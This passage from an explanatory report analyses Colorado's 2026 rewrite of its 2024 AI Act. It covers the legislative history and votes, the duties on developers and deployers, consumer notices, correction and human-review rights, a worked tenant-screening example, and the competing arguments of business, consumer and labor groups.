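| Business and technology | Colorado Technology Association (two witnesses) | Colorado Chamber of Commerce; Consumer Data Industry Association; American Innovators Network |
| Hospitals, doctors and schools | Colorado Hospital Association; American College of Emergency Physicians, Colorado chapter; Colorado Association of School Executives | None |
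| Labor | Colorado Education Association | Communications Workers of America Local 7799; Boulder Area Labor Council |
| Advocacy and research groups | ACLU of Colorado; Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition (two witnesses); Community Economic Defense Project; Colorado Consumer Health Initiative | Consumer Reports; Data & Society Research Institute; Towards Justice; Women's Foundation of Colorado |
| Individuals | Michelle Dally | Jed Brown |

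The agreement held up better than the March caveats had suggested. Robinson, Molina, Gose and Morris Saunders all testified for the bill. Furman asked for amendments on the Chamber's behalf, but she had told The Gazette that the proposal was probably as strong as it could be and that lawmakers had largely respected the group's consensus.

Labor, consumer and research groups made most of the requests for amendments, though business groups made some too. Unions disagreed among themselves, as did business groups. The teachers' union supported the bill, while the communications workers wanted to change it. The technology association also supported it, but the Chamber did not fully support it. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, speaking for a coalition of labor and civic groups, had described himself days earlier as "cautiously optimistic". He said the coalition would keep watching the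 bill's required disclosures for workers, patients and consumers.

The committee adopted two amendments from the sponsors without objection, then approved the bill 5 to 0. In August, Rodriguez's attempt to replace the 2024 Act had cleared each of its Senate committees by a single vote.

### Passage and signing

The bill moved quickly after that. Legislators adopted four more amendments as it went through the two chambers, and the final title includes an appropriation that the introduced version did not mention. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives the votes:

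| Date | Stage | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
| May 7 | Senate, third reading | 34–1 |
| May 8 | House Judiciary Committee | 11–0 |
| May 8 | House Appropriations Committee | 10–1 |
| May 9 | House, third reading | 57–6 |
| May 12 | Senate, final passage with the House's amendments | 34–1 |

The enacted law includes the end date Rodriguez wanted for the right to cure. The attorney general must offer businesses a chance to fix a violation only in cases begun before January 1, 2030.

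The legislature passed the bill 11 days after its introduction. That left outside groups little time to study the text, although the working group's draft had been public since March. Legislators also had a strong reason to pass something, because the 2024 Act was due to take effect seven weeks later, so the lopsided votes are weak evidence of how many would have chosen this text if they had been starting afresh. In the Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Bacon credited the group with helping the legislature find the right framework.

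Polis signed the bill on May 14, the day after the session ended. Representatives of large technology companies, business associations, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition stood beside him, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026). Bacon said she hoped the talks between businesses and consumers would be an example for other legislation.

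Rodriguez said before the signing that the law offered consumers meaningful protections without hampering developers. At the ceremony, Rodriguez described the bill as one "that nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with". The Denver Post called it a "significant rewrite, and weakening" of the 2024 rules, but noted that Colorado would still be one of the few states to regulate potentially discriminatory AI in such decisions.

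## What the proposal requires of developers and deployers

The March draft removed the 2024 Act's duties to look for discrimination and prevent it. Instead, it required businesses to tell people when software had influenced a decision about them, and to give anyone the decision went against a way to correct their data and ask for the decision to be reviewed. Mayer Brown considered the draft closer to privacy-law rules on automated decisions than to AI laws like the European Union's. Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, calls it a "disclosure-and-transparency model".

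The 2024 Act already required notices, corrections and appeals alongside its preventive duties. The draft kept those three requirements but rewrote them, mostly in businesses' favor.

### What the draft deletes

The Colorado AI Policy Work Group left out:

- the duty of developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination
- deployers' risk-management programs
- deployers' impact assessments and yearly checks for discrimination
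- reports to the attorney general about discrimination or the risk of it
- the public statements in which developers and deployers described their high-risk systems

The proposal also removes the presumption of reasonable care, which had no purpose without the duty, and the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees. Small deployers lose little, because the draft no longer requires anyone to do the work they were exempt from.

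The draft does not use the phrase "algorithmic discrimination", and where it mentions discrimination, it relies on Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. A lender could therefore meet every duty in the draft while using a score that disadvantages a protected group. The lender could still lose a lawsuit under the existing laws, because complying with the draft is no defense, but the draft would not require the lender to check for the problem beforehand.

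The draft also omits the 2024 Act's general requirement to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. Colorado has since passed a separate chatbot law, House Bill 26-1263. From January 1, 2027, it requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, according to the Colorado Attorney General.

### What developers owe

Under the draft, developers mainly have to supply information. A developer must give each deployer:

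- a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them
- the system's known limitations, including known risks and the circumstances in which nobody should use it
- instructions for using and monitoring the system, and for human review of its output
- any other information the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to consumers

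The last item supports the rest of the scheme, because a landlord who buys scores from a vendor can explain a score's effect to a renter only if the vendor has explained it to the landlord.

Unlike the 2024 Act, the draft does not require developers to disclose how they tested the system or what they did about bias. It also limits their disclosures to "known" risks, whereas the 2024 Act's duty of care extended to reasonably foreseeable ones. A developer that never tests its product for bias may have no known risk of bias to report, so it could disclose less than a developer that does test. Large customers can still insist on seeing test results before they sign a contract, but the draft does not entitle them to any.

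Developers must also notify deployers of material updates within "a reasonable time", which the draft does not state in days. An update is material if the developer knows or should know that it is likely to affect the system's performance in a way that matters for its intended use, or to change that use. The definition covers new model parameters and default settings. A vendor that raised its default pass mark from 55 to 60 would probably have to tell its customers, but it would not have to tell them about fixing a typo on the results page. Developers must also give notice of changes to a system's limitations or the measures that reduce its risks.

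A developer may withhold trade secrets and legally protected information if it tells the deployer it has done so. It must keep records for three years. These records may include version numbers, change logs and the documents it gave to deployers.

The 2026 Act has nearly the same list, and the attorney general is writing rules to fill in the details. His office proposed a first version in August. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a developer to state which types of consequential decision its system is and is not meant for. The developer would also have to describe its training data in enough detail to show whether they included sensitive or biometric data, and cite its legal authority for withholding any information.

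The rules would also require a "midstream developer", meaning a company that builds someone else's covered ADMT into its own product, to obtain the original developer's documents and make them available to its own customers. Without this rule, the business that uses a model might not receive information from the company that trained it.

The rules could still change. The department issued a revised draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expects the final version only shortly before the January 1 start date.

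### Notices before and after a decision

The March draft requires deployers to give two notices. The first is a "clear and conspicuous" statement that the business uses covered ADMT for consequential decisions, with directions for finding out more. A prominent public notice is enough if people can easily see it where they deal with the business, so a bank could put a link on its loan application page. The 2024 Act also required deployers to describe the system at this stage.

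The 2026 Act now requires deployers to give this notice before using the system. It also makes the wording more personal by requiring them to say that they have used or will use the technology in a decision "affecting the consumer". But deployers can still give the notice through a public posting, so many people may see no difference.

The second notice is for people who receive an adverse outcome. Within 30 calendar days, the deployer must give them:

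- a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the covered ADMT played in it
- a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used
- directions for requesting their personal data and correcting mistakes in it
- directions for requesting human review

Unlike the 2024 Act, the draft does not require the deployer to give the reasons for its decision. A landlord could satisfy the first item in the draft's list by writing that a leasing agent had considered an automated score along with the application. This would describe the system's role without telling the applicant the reason for the decision. The law firm Davis Polk lists "detailed consumer disclosures" among the elements of the 2024 Act that the 2026 Act omits.

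The working group's draft left some details to the attorney general. It required him to adopt rules on the second notice by the end of 2026 and suggested examples for different sectors. The Colorado General Assembly kept this requirement and also required rules on correction and human review.

The August proposal would restore much of what the draft had dropped from the second notice. The Colorado Department of Law would require deployers to:

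- state the principal reasons for the outcome "with specificity", so that "credit score and length of employment" would do but a reference to internal policies would not
- disclose any score that was among the principal reasons, and the personal data behind it
- identify any inference about the person that was among the principal reasons, such as a guess at their socioeconomic status from where they live
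- name any fact that led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580
- say what was missing, if they turned someone down because of incomplete information

People who then asked for more information would learn the name of every data source, including the original source of any data supplied by a broker. A deployer would break the law if it could not explain how the system influenced its decision, which could deter businesses from buying systems that nobody can explain.

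It is debatable whether the attorney general can go this far. The 2026 Act directs him to "clarify and implement" a notice that describes the decision and the system's role, and it does not mention reasons. Business groups have noticed the general problem. Crenshaw objects, without singling out reasons, that several provisions of the October draft still go beyond the statute's text.

Under the March draft, deployers need not reveal trade secrets in either notice, though they must tell the person if they withhold something. They also need not disclose anything that would compromise legally required fraud prevention or cybersecurity programs. Notices must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English.

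Deployers must also keep records for three years after each decision. These must include whatever is "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". The draft's examples are version identifiers, change logs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks, which would help an investigator work out which version of a system a business was using. The examples do not include scores or results for different groups, which an investigator would need to find a pattern of discrimination.

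### The right to correct data

Under the draft, people can request corrections to "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data" that a business used in a consequential decision, but not to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The draft does not define "protected evaluations".

A renter could therefore correct a false eviction record, but not the score a system calculated from it. A job applicant could correct the dates of a previous job, but not a prediction that she would quit within a year. This limit makes some sense, because a prediction is not a fact that anyone can look up, and a right to rewrite scores would amount to a right to reverse decisions. The weakness is that the draft does not require the deployer to rerun the system with the corrected data, so someone who wants a new decision must also request reconsideration.

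The draft let people correct data whatever the outcome of the decision. The 2026 Act gives them this right only after an adverse outcome, but it also overrides several exceptions in Colorado's privacy law that could have prevented people from using the right, including exceptions to who counts as a consumer.

### The right to human review

After an adverse outcome, a person may ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of the decision. The draft's definition is fairly demanding. The reviewer must:

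- have authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision, which rules out a call-center worker who can only read out the result
- consider "relevant, available primary evidence", such as a renter's pay stubs or court file, instead of relying on the score alone
- have training for the task, though the draft does not say what kind or how much
- "not default to the system output", so the reviewer may agree with the system but has to form a judgment first
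- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the main factors behind it

The reviewer does not need to see source code, model weights or other trade secrets. Meeting the final requirement depends on the developer's documents, because a landlord's staff cannot know the main factors behind a score unless the developer discloses them.

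It would be hardest to check whether a reviewer had defaulted to the system. A reviewer who upheld 500 rejections in a row might have deferred to the software, or the software might have been right each time. Written reasons would help show which, but the draft does not require them. It also sets no deadline for the review and does not require a reviewer other than the person who made the original decision. The 2026 Act does not address these points either. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the attorney general's August rules contain detailed standards for meaningful human review.

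The right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 Act had required human review of appeals if it was "technically feasible", a much easier condition to meet because a person can nearly always reread an application. An employer with 10,000 rejected applicants could argue that rereading every application was feasible but not commercially reasonable. Neither the draft nor the 2026 Act defines "commercially reasonable", so its meaning may depend on the human review rules that the Act directs the attorney general to write.

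The draft says that a person may request a review but does not say that the deployer must grant one. The 2026 Act says that the deployer "shall provide" the opportunity, within the same commercial limit. The bill already had that wording when it was introduced. For consumers, this duty may be the most useful difference between the draft and the Act.

### How the rules would apply to a rejected renter

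Suppose Ana, who is Black, applies for an apartment in Pueblo. The landlord has 80 employees and buys scores from a tenant-screening vendor. Ana scores 41 out of 100. The leasing agent normally wants at least 60 and turns her down.

Two eviction cases lowered Ana's score. One was against another woman with the same name, and the other was against Ana, but she won it. The vendor's model counts every case a landlord files, whoever wins. Suppose also that counting cases this way lowers the scores of Black applicants more than those of white applicants who pay their rent just as reliably.

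The score was a real factor in the decision and changed the result, so both laws would apply. The landlord and the vendor would owe the following:

| Step | 2024 Act | March draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the landlord uses the scores | Both businesses use reasonable care and publish a statement about the system. The vendor documents its uses, data, testing and bias risks. The landlord runs a risk-management program and completes an impact assessment. | The vendor documents the system's uses, training data, known limitations and instructions. The landlord has no duty to assess the system. |
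| When Ana applies | The landlord tells her about the system and its purpose, and gives contact details. | The landlord gives a general notice, which can be a link on the application page. |
| When the landlord rejects her | The landlord gives the principal reasons, the score's contribution, and the type and source of the data. | Within 30 days, the landlord describes the decision and the score's role, and explains how to find out more. |
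| If she objects | She can correct her data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. | She can correct her data but not the score, and request human review to the extent commercially reasonable. |
| While the landlord keeps using the scores | The landlord checks for discrimination every year. Either business reports discrimination it discovers to the attorney general within 90 days. | The vendor tells the landlord about material updates. Both businesses keep records for three years. |

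Under the 2024 Act, the landlord should have explained to Ana that eviction records counted against her and where those records came from. She could then have disputed the case that was not hers and appealed the decision to a person.

She could reach the same point under the March draft, but it would take her longer:

1. She receives a notice up to 30 days after the rejection. It may say only that an automated screening score contributed to the decision.
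2. She asks for more information, and learns the vendor's name and that the system used court records.
3. She requests her personal data and finds the two eviction cases.
4. She asks for a correction, and sends a court document showing that the defendant in one case had a different date of birth.
5. She asks for human review, so that someone will reconsider the application with the correct information.

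A reviewer who followed the definition would look at the court files and Ana's income, and could approve her despite the score. The landlord might instead refuse a review as commercially unreasonable. The draft does not require the landlord to hold the apartment in the meantime, and after a month somebody else will probably have rented it. Correcting the record could still help Ana with her next application, but only if the vendor corrects its copy too. The draft does not say that a landlord must pass a correction to the vendor.

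The August rules would save Ana some of these steps. In a similar example in the rules, a landlord who charges a renter a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 has to disclose that score. Ana's notice would likewise have to give her score of 41 and state that it was based on her eviction history. It would also link to a page naming the vendor and each source of data, which she could read immediately.

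The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers many tenant-screening reports. A landlord who rejects someone because of a covered report must already name the company that supplied it and explain how to dispute errors. The March draft let creditors combine their federal and state notices, and the August rules would extend this to other deployers, including landlords. A landlord who sent the federal notice within 30 days would have to add information about the system and the renter's state rights, but not the principal reasons or the score. If the federal notice also left those out, Ana could learn less from this landlord than from one the federal law did not cover.

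None of these versions lets Ana remove the record of the case she won, because it is accurate. A reviewer could decide to ignore it, which would help Ana, but the vendor's model would keep lowering the scores of other Black applicants.

Under the 2024 Act, the landlord's yearly check might have uncovered this pattern. The landlord would then have had to notify the attorney general, and the vendor, once it had a credible report of the problem, would have had to warn its other known customers. Under the March draft, neither business has to look for the pattern. If the vendor happened to find it, it would probably have to tell landlords as a known risk, but not the attorney general. Ana could still sue for discrimination under existing law, but her own file would not show how the model scored anyone else.

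## The case for the rewrite from the governor and business

Under the 2024 Act, Ana's landlord would have had to check its tenant scores for discrimination every year, even though it had not built the scoring system and could not see how the vendor had trained it. Polis and the business groups thought Colorado had given this work to the wrong businesses. They also thought the Act covered too much software and that a state regulating alone would lose companies.

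### The burden on businesses that buy software

Burrows, the venture capitalist on the working group, told Coltrain and Klamann that the 2024 Act was full of "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses". He said it would have affected every company his firm works with.

Small businesses, schools and hospitals also feared penalties for bias in their systems, even if the bias came from open-source software, according to The Gazette. They probably overestimated this risk, because the presumption of reasonable care would have helped any business that carried out its other duties, though those duties were what made the Act expensive.

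The cost would have been hardest on young companies. In Denver7's *Colorado lawmakers consider bill to regulate artificial intelligence*, a start-up owner named Kinnebrew called the reporting requirements "quite onerous for a startup", though perhaps not for Google or Apple, and said she might leave the state. The Act's small-business exemption covered only deployers, so the complaint is stronger for a start-up that sells hiring software than for a restaurant that buys it.

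Schools and hospitals buy a lot of software but rarely build it. Gose, who spoke for school executives, said the March draft would free districts from paperwork for most of what they do, without "unfunded mandates". The Colorado Hospital Association told The Gazette that health care rules already protect patients "regardless of the technology used", but it wanted extra safeguards for AI tools that no Colorado-based provider oversees. Obermeyer's study showed, however, that existing rules do not always expose bias.

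The Sum & Substance reported that schools and companies worried most about unlimited appeals, which some warned would take up most of their staff. Suppose an employer uses a screening tool to reject 5,000 applicants, and one in five appeals. At half an hour each, the appeals would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time. That is a real burden, but it would occupy far less than most of a large employer's staff. The burden would be heavier for a small school district, and nobody could tell in advance how many people would appeal.

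### Definitions that were hard to apply

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that legislators should have targeted harm instead of a technology. In a letter to the first task force, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), the group wrote that defining AI without regulating all consumer software was "difficult if not impossible". (The letter is dated December 2025, ten months after the task force reported, so the group probably wrote it in 2024.) It saw the Act's long list of excluded technologies as a tacit admission of this difficulty. It also objected that a business could avoid the Act's duties by making the same decisions offline, and suggested closing any gaps in civil rights law sector by sector.

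Even economists who studied the Act had trouble with its scope. In *Unintended Costs*, a study for the Common Sense Institute, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) sorted 31 uses of AI by whether they involved consequential decisions. They answered "yes" for choosing which ads to show a person and for setting dynamic prices on shopping sites, and "maybe" for dating apps. Advertising, shopping and dating are not among the eight areas the Act covers. If specialists could misread the law this way, a small employer could too, and would then overestimate what the law would cost it.

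Weiser, who would have enforced the Act, shared some of these concerns and referred to its "unintended and problematic consequences" in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025). Burrows thought the March draft fixed the definitions and called it "much more surgical".

### The cost of regulating alone

Polis was already worried about Colorado "going it alone" when he signed the 2024 Act. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce (2024) had told legislators that it agreed with the bill's intent but that untested rules would make the state an "outlier" and shut out start-ups that could not afford to comply. In August 2025, when some groups wanted to change Rodriguez's Sunshine Act, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* (2025) that their changes would have set Colorado apart from every other state.

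A company that sells the same product nationwide would have to adapt it for Colorado, apply Colorado's rules everywhere, or stop selling in the state. Each choice costs money, and a state with a small share of the company's customers has little leverage. This is a good argument for matching other states' rules, but it explains less well why a company would move its offices. The 2024 Act applied to developers and deployers doing business in Colorado wherever they were based, so a software company that moved to Texas would escape it only by giving up its Colorado business. An employer had more to gain from moving jobs, because the Act covered decisions about Colorado residents but not applicants in Texas.

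The 2026 Act reduces but does not remove the disadvantage of regulating alone. Rodriguez said Colorado would be the only state to require notices when AI makes consequential decisions, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). However, California's privacy regulator had finalized rules in September 2025 that give consumers rights over automated decisions.

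### Which businesses were satisfied

Furman told senators on May 5 that the working group had found a balance "while trying to protect Colorado's competitiveness", according to Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026). In March, Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association said she wanted to protect consumers "while enabling innovation to thrive". Her association, the hospitals and the school executives supported the bill.

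The Chamber's position was less clear. Axios and the Chamber's news site, The Sum & Substance, described Furman as supporting the bill, but the Colorado General Assembly recorded her as asking for amendments. The official summary does not include the amendments she wanted or the requests of the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus and background-check companies. On May 13, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) said its leadership had helped shape the bill.

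Other business groups made specific requests:

- Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network wanted the right to cure to continue after 2030. He called it a "critical Band-Aid", especially for small developers with much larger customers.
- Andrew Wood of TechNet wanted notices after an adverse outcome to give only the categories of information behind it, because he feared that companies would have to reveal proprietary information.
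- ATA Action (2026), which lobbies for telehealth providers, did not oppose the bill's intent but wanted clearer terms before it went any further.

Wood's worry seems overstated, since the March draft already let deployers withhold trade secrets. Rodriguez rejected Onumah's argument, saying in Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026) that people who build the technology should know by 2030 whether they are giving a disclosure. He also attributed the rewrite to the money spent on the issue, which he told the committee could have built a new wing of the Capitol.

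### Palantir's move to Miami

The best-known evidence that the 2024 Act drove companies away is Palantir's move from Denver to Miami. Palantir, a data-analysis company worth more than $300 billion, was then Colorado's largest public company. On February 17, 2026, a month before the working group finished, it announced in a one-line post that it had moved its headquarters. Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) reported that the new address was a co-working space in nearby Aventura.

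Palantir did mention Colorado's law in the annual report it released that day. It told investors that the law "mirrors language and several provisions appearing in" the EU's AI Act, and that complying with such obligations "may be difficult, onerous, and costly". Complete Colorado's *Palantir's sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, presented the remark about the law's similarity to the EU's act as the company's explanation for leaving.

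But Palantir made these remarks in a list of business risks and did not give them as reasons for the move. It also warned investors about its reliance on Amazon's servers and about earthquakes near San Francisco. Palantir had raised the Colorado law in its previous annual report too, according to The Gazette's editorial *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026). The Gazette agreed that the state was hostile to business but acknowledged that the company had given no official reason for leaving.

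Palantir may have had other reasons to leave Denver. Protesters had targeted its headquarters there over its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Israeli military. The Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a ‘risk factor’ for tech firm that just moved* found that the company had also listed protests as a risk in both annual reports, and that only the newer one linked them to higher expenses and possible litigation. Peter Thiel, Palantir's chairman, had recently announced he was moving his investment firm to Miami. The head of the Denver Metro Chamber cited costs and the business climate. A union organizer who had helped plan protests told CBS News that no single thing drove the company out, but named both the protests and the AI law.

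The law may have contributed to Palantir's decision to move its headquarters, but it is a weak explanation by itself. Moving would not have exempted any business the company did in Colorado from the law, and the state was already rewriting it.

The number of jobs that left with the headquarters is also unclear. Palantir had not said how many of its Denver employees would move. Polis told The Colorado Sun (2026) that he believed as many as 600 people worked directly or indirectly for the company in the state. Denver7's *Departure of Colorado’s largest public company Palantir could mean economic pain* reports that the Common Sense Institute counted 87 employees in Denver but estimated that Colorado would lose 724 jobs if they left. In its earlier study of the AI law, the institute had assumed that each technology job supports 2.67 others. At that rate, 87 employees would account for about 320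 jobs, including their own.

### Other companies that left

The Colorado Chamber Foundation counted 98 companies that had moved or cut back operations, or chosen another state for a new site, since 2019. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece in The Colorado Sun, cited the foundation's report as evidence that the 2024 Act helped cause a "tech-exodus".

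The timing gives this claim some support. The Gazette (2026) reported that 27 of the losses came in 2025, up from an average of about 12 a year before that. But the count includes companies outside technology, and more than five of the seven years it covers came before the Act. The foundation listed taxes, regulation, business climate and the supply of talent as reasons for moving, and noted that companies often do not disclose why they leave. California was the second most common destination after Texas, so light regulation cannot have been the only attraction.

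The share of businesses unlikely to invest in Colorado rose from 25% to 34% in a year in the Chamber's polling, according to Steamboat Pilot & Today's *Nearly 100 Colorado businesses have left or scaled back operations since 2019*. This suggests growing pessimism, but the polling doesn't isolate the AI law's effect. Polis rejected the idea of a decline, saying "far more" companies were moving to Colorado than leaving, PYMNTS reported. That view is consistent with wanting a law that costs businesses less.

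### Estimates of lost jobs

Opponents of the 2024 Act often say it would have cost Colorado 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in economic output by 2030. The figures come from the Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group founded by business and community leaders that describes itself as nonpartisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise". Its economists made several assumptions about the Act's direct effects, then used a commercial model of the state economy to estimate the wider losses:

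| Assumption | Jobs lost in 2030 | Output (GDP) lost in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in venture capital investment falls 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture capital investment falls 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Spending on human resources technology rises 10% | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Production costs rise 1% in six industries | About 40,000 | More than $4 billion |

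The "jobs lost" in the first three rows are jobs that the economy would not add, rather than existing jobs that would disappear.

The 17% and 39.6% figures come from research by Jia, Jin and Wagman on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. They found that the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by at least 17% after the law took effect, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. For its smallest estimate, the institute expected Colorado's economy to grow by $28 billion in 2026, which would normally bring about $292 million in new venture investment. A 17% cut would remove about $50 million of that.

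The institute called its estimate of 764 jobs "more likely" than its estimate of 328. It then applied roughly the same 40% cut to the growth of the whole technology sector, which produced a figure 40 times as large. The GDPR research does not support this step, because it found a fall in the money raised per venture deal, not in the growth of an industry. Colorado's technology sector also includes many companies that do not raise venture capital or make software for consequential decisions. Even the smaller estimates assume that Colorado's law would deter investors as much as the GDPR, which is broader and covers personal data across the economy.

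The estimate of 40,000 jobs depends on a 1% rise in costs, which the institute chose because it had little data. It called this "highly conservative", but the study also reports that companies spend about 1.5% of their operating expenses on human resources. A 1% rise would therefore be like every company in the six industries, including those that use no high-risk AI, increasing its human resources spending by about two-thirds. The institute took the 10% rise in human resources technology spending from research on how many work tasks language models could affect, which does not measure the cost of complying with a law.

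The study's summary also gives $8.9 billion as lost personal income, but the main text gives that figure as lost business sales and puts lost income at $4.1 billion. The economists mostly left out effects on consumers, so they counted no benefit from preventing discrimination.

Another widely quoted figure has a similar weakness. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, estimated that comparable rules would cost Florida $38 billion. According to the Common Sense Institute, the estimate came from simply assuming a 1% loss of productivity.

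Models like these can estimate how a loss of a given size might spread through an economy, but not how large the initial loss would be. Nobody had to comply with the 2024 Act, so there are no compliance costs to measure. Businesses may still have spent money preparing for it or put off investments because of it, and a survey of those costs would be better evidence than the models. The estimates also do not measure how much the rewrite saves. They compare the 2024 Act with having no such law, but businesses will still have to pay for the notices, corrections and reviews the 2026 Act requires.

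## The case for stronger protection from consumer, disability and labor groups

A coalition of consumer, civil rights and labor groups wanted the 2024 Act to go further, while business groups thought it already went too far. In a December 2024 letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), the coalition urged policymakers to "maintain and strengthen" the Act. It valued the Act's notices to consumers and its broad definition of covered systems, and said this definition made the law harder to evade. The coalition's slides presenting the letter, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, also list impact assessments among the provisions it liked.

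The signers included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports and Towards Justice, a legal nonprofit that represents workers. By May 2026 they had split over the bill based on the March draft. The ACLU supported it, Consumer Reports and Towards Justice asked for amendments, and the AFL-CIO accepted it with open regret. Their statements suggest they disagreed more about whether to risk the agreement by asking for stronger protections than about what a good law would contain.

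### What the supporters gained

Consumer Reports (2025) argued before the rewrite that people often do not know that AI plays any part in decisions about them, and that they have no recourse when an algorithm rejects them using incorrect, biased or illegally obtained information. In its May 2024 survey of more than 2,000 American adults, large majorities wanted explanations of AI-driven hiring decisions and a right to correct the data.

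The March draft gave people some of this through notices, a right to correction and human review. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU told senators that the bill would help people "understand how the systems shape outcomes", Axios reported.

These rights also apply at work. Under the 2026 Act, employees and job applicants count as consumers, which matters to a union like the Colorado Education Association.

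Human review may be especially useful to disabled people, whom the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition represents. For example, a hiring tool might mark an applicant down for a two-year gap in her work history when she was recovering from an injury. She could not correct the record, because it is accurate, but she could explain the gap to a reviewer with the authority to override the result.

Supporters of stronger protection gained less on requiring reasons for decisions. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Rodriguez said that people who lose a job or a home to an automated system "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The 2026 Act does not guarantee this, though the attorney general's proposed rules would. In Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus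 from risk to transparency* (2026), privacy lawyer David Stauss said that the new law offers "limited rights in narrow circumstances".

### Why they did not hold out for more

The 2024 Act gave consumers much more protection on paper, but Weiser had already agreed not to enforce it yet because of xAI's lawsuit, which the U.S. Department of Justice had joined. If the groups had defeated the bill, they would have kept a law with strong duties but no enforcement, at least for a while.

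Another delay would have risked even weaker protection for consumers, because each attempted rewrite had done less to prevent harm than the last. Rodriguez's spring 2025 bill kept impact assessments, his August bill required only developers to analyze the risk of discrimination, and the March draft required neither.

Advocates saw their position weakening. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in 2025 that the technology industry felt "buoyed by their power in D.C.", as quoted by Zweifel-Keegan. A year later Dennis Dougherty, head of the Colorado AFL-CIO, told a House committee that the new bill "may be the best we can do right now", according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*.

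Dougherty added that the bill did not properly protect workers and should not be a model for other states. The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026) reported that Polis called the bill "a model for the rest of the country" when he signed it.

Dougherty had sounded warmer a week earlier, when he spoke for the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology (PART), a coalition that labor and civic groups formed after the working group released its draft. Its members include the AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Education Association and the Cross-Disability Coalition, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026). PART called the bill a "good first step" after it passed. It probably could not have said much more, because some of its member groups were satisfied with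 the bill and others were not.

### The amendments other groups requested

At the Senate hearing on May 5, groups that wanted a stronger bill focused on the right to cure, fuller disclosures and a right for individuals to sue, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The General Assembly's hearing summary does not include what the Boulder Area Labor Council and others requested, but The Sum & Substance reported several witnesses' requests in more detail.

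Jade Kelly, president of Communications Workers of America Local 7799, wanted to remove the 60-day cure period, which she said strips workers and consumers of one of their main protections against discrimination. The AFL-CIO also asked the sponsors to remove it, without success.

Kelly's description is a little too broad. The right to cure covers violations of the new law, such as failing to notify someone, and does not protect an employer from a lawsuit under existing anti-discrimination law. But it weakens the duty to give notice. Suppose a company sends no notices for a year because it has not read the law. If the attorney general finds out, the company can avoid a penalty by fixing the problem within 60 days. By then, the people it rejected early in the year will probably have found other jobs or given up. In the version of the bill that Reed Smith described, the company would lose this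 chance if its violation was knowing or repeated.

The AFL-CIO's Robert Lindgren objected that workers would lose the risk analyses and impact assessments required by the 2024 Act. Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute wanted both developers and deployers to audit their systems every year and report the results. Her proposal was in some ways stricter than the 2024 Act, which required a yearly check only from deployers and did not make them report a check that found no discrimination.

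Rodriguez had wanted something similar. Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026) reports that he privately tried to bring back impact assessments, with some legal protection for companies that completed them. He dropped the idea because venture capitalists and start-ups objected and it could have broken the agreement. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, called that "the wrong choice", since an assessment can catch bias before it affects anyone. She sympathized with small companies but said a burdensome assessment could still be a good one.

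Jim Samuel, a professor at Rutgers University, told the same reporters that he preferred transparency. He argued that data will always contain bias because people are biased, and that adjusting the data would have unintended consequences. His argument suggests that no system will be perfect, but it is a weak reason not to measure a system's bias. In Obermeyer's hospital case, for instance, the developer could have predicted illness instead of cost. Samuel also said he would need an explanation if a lender rejected him, but the 2026 Act does not clearly entitle him to one.

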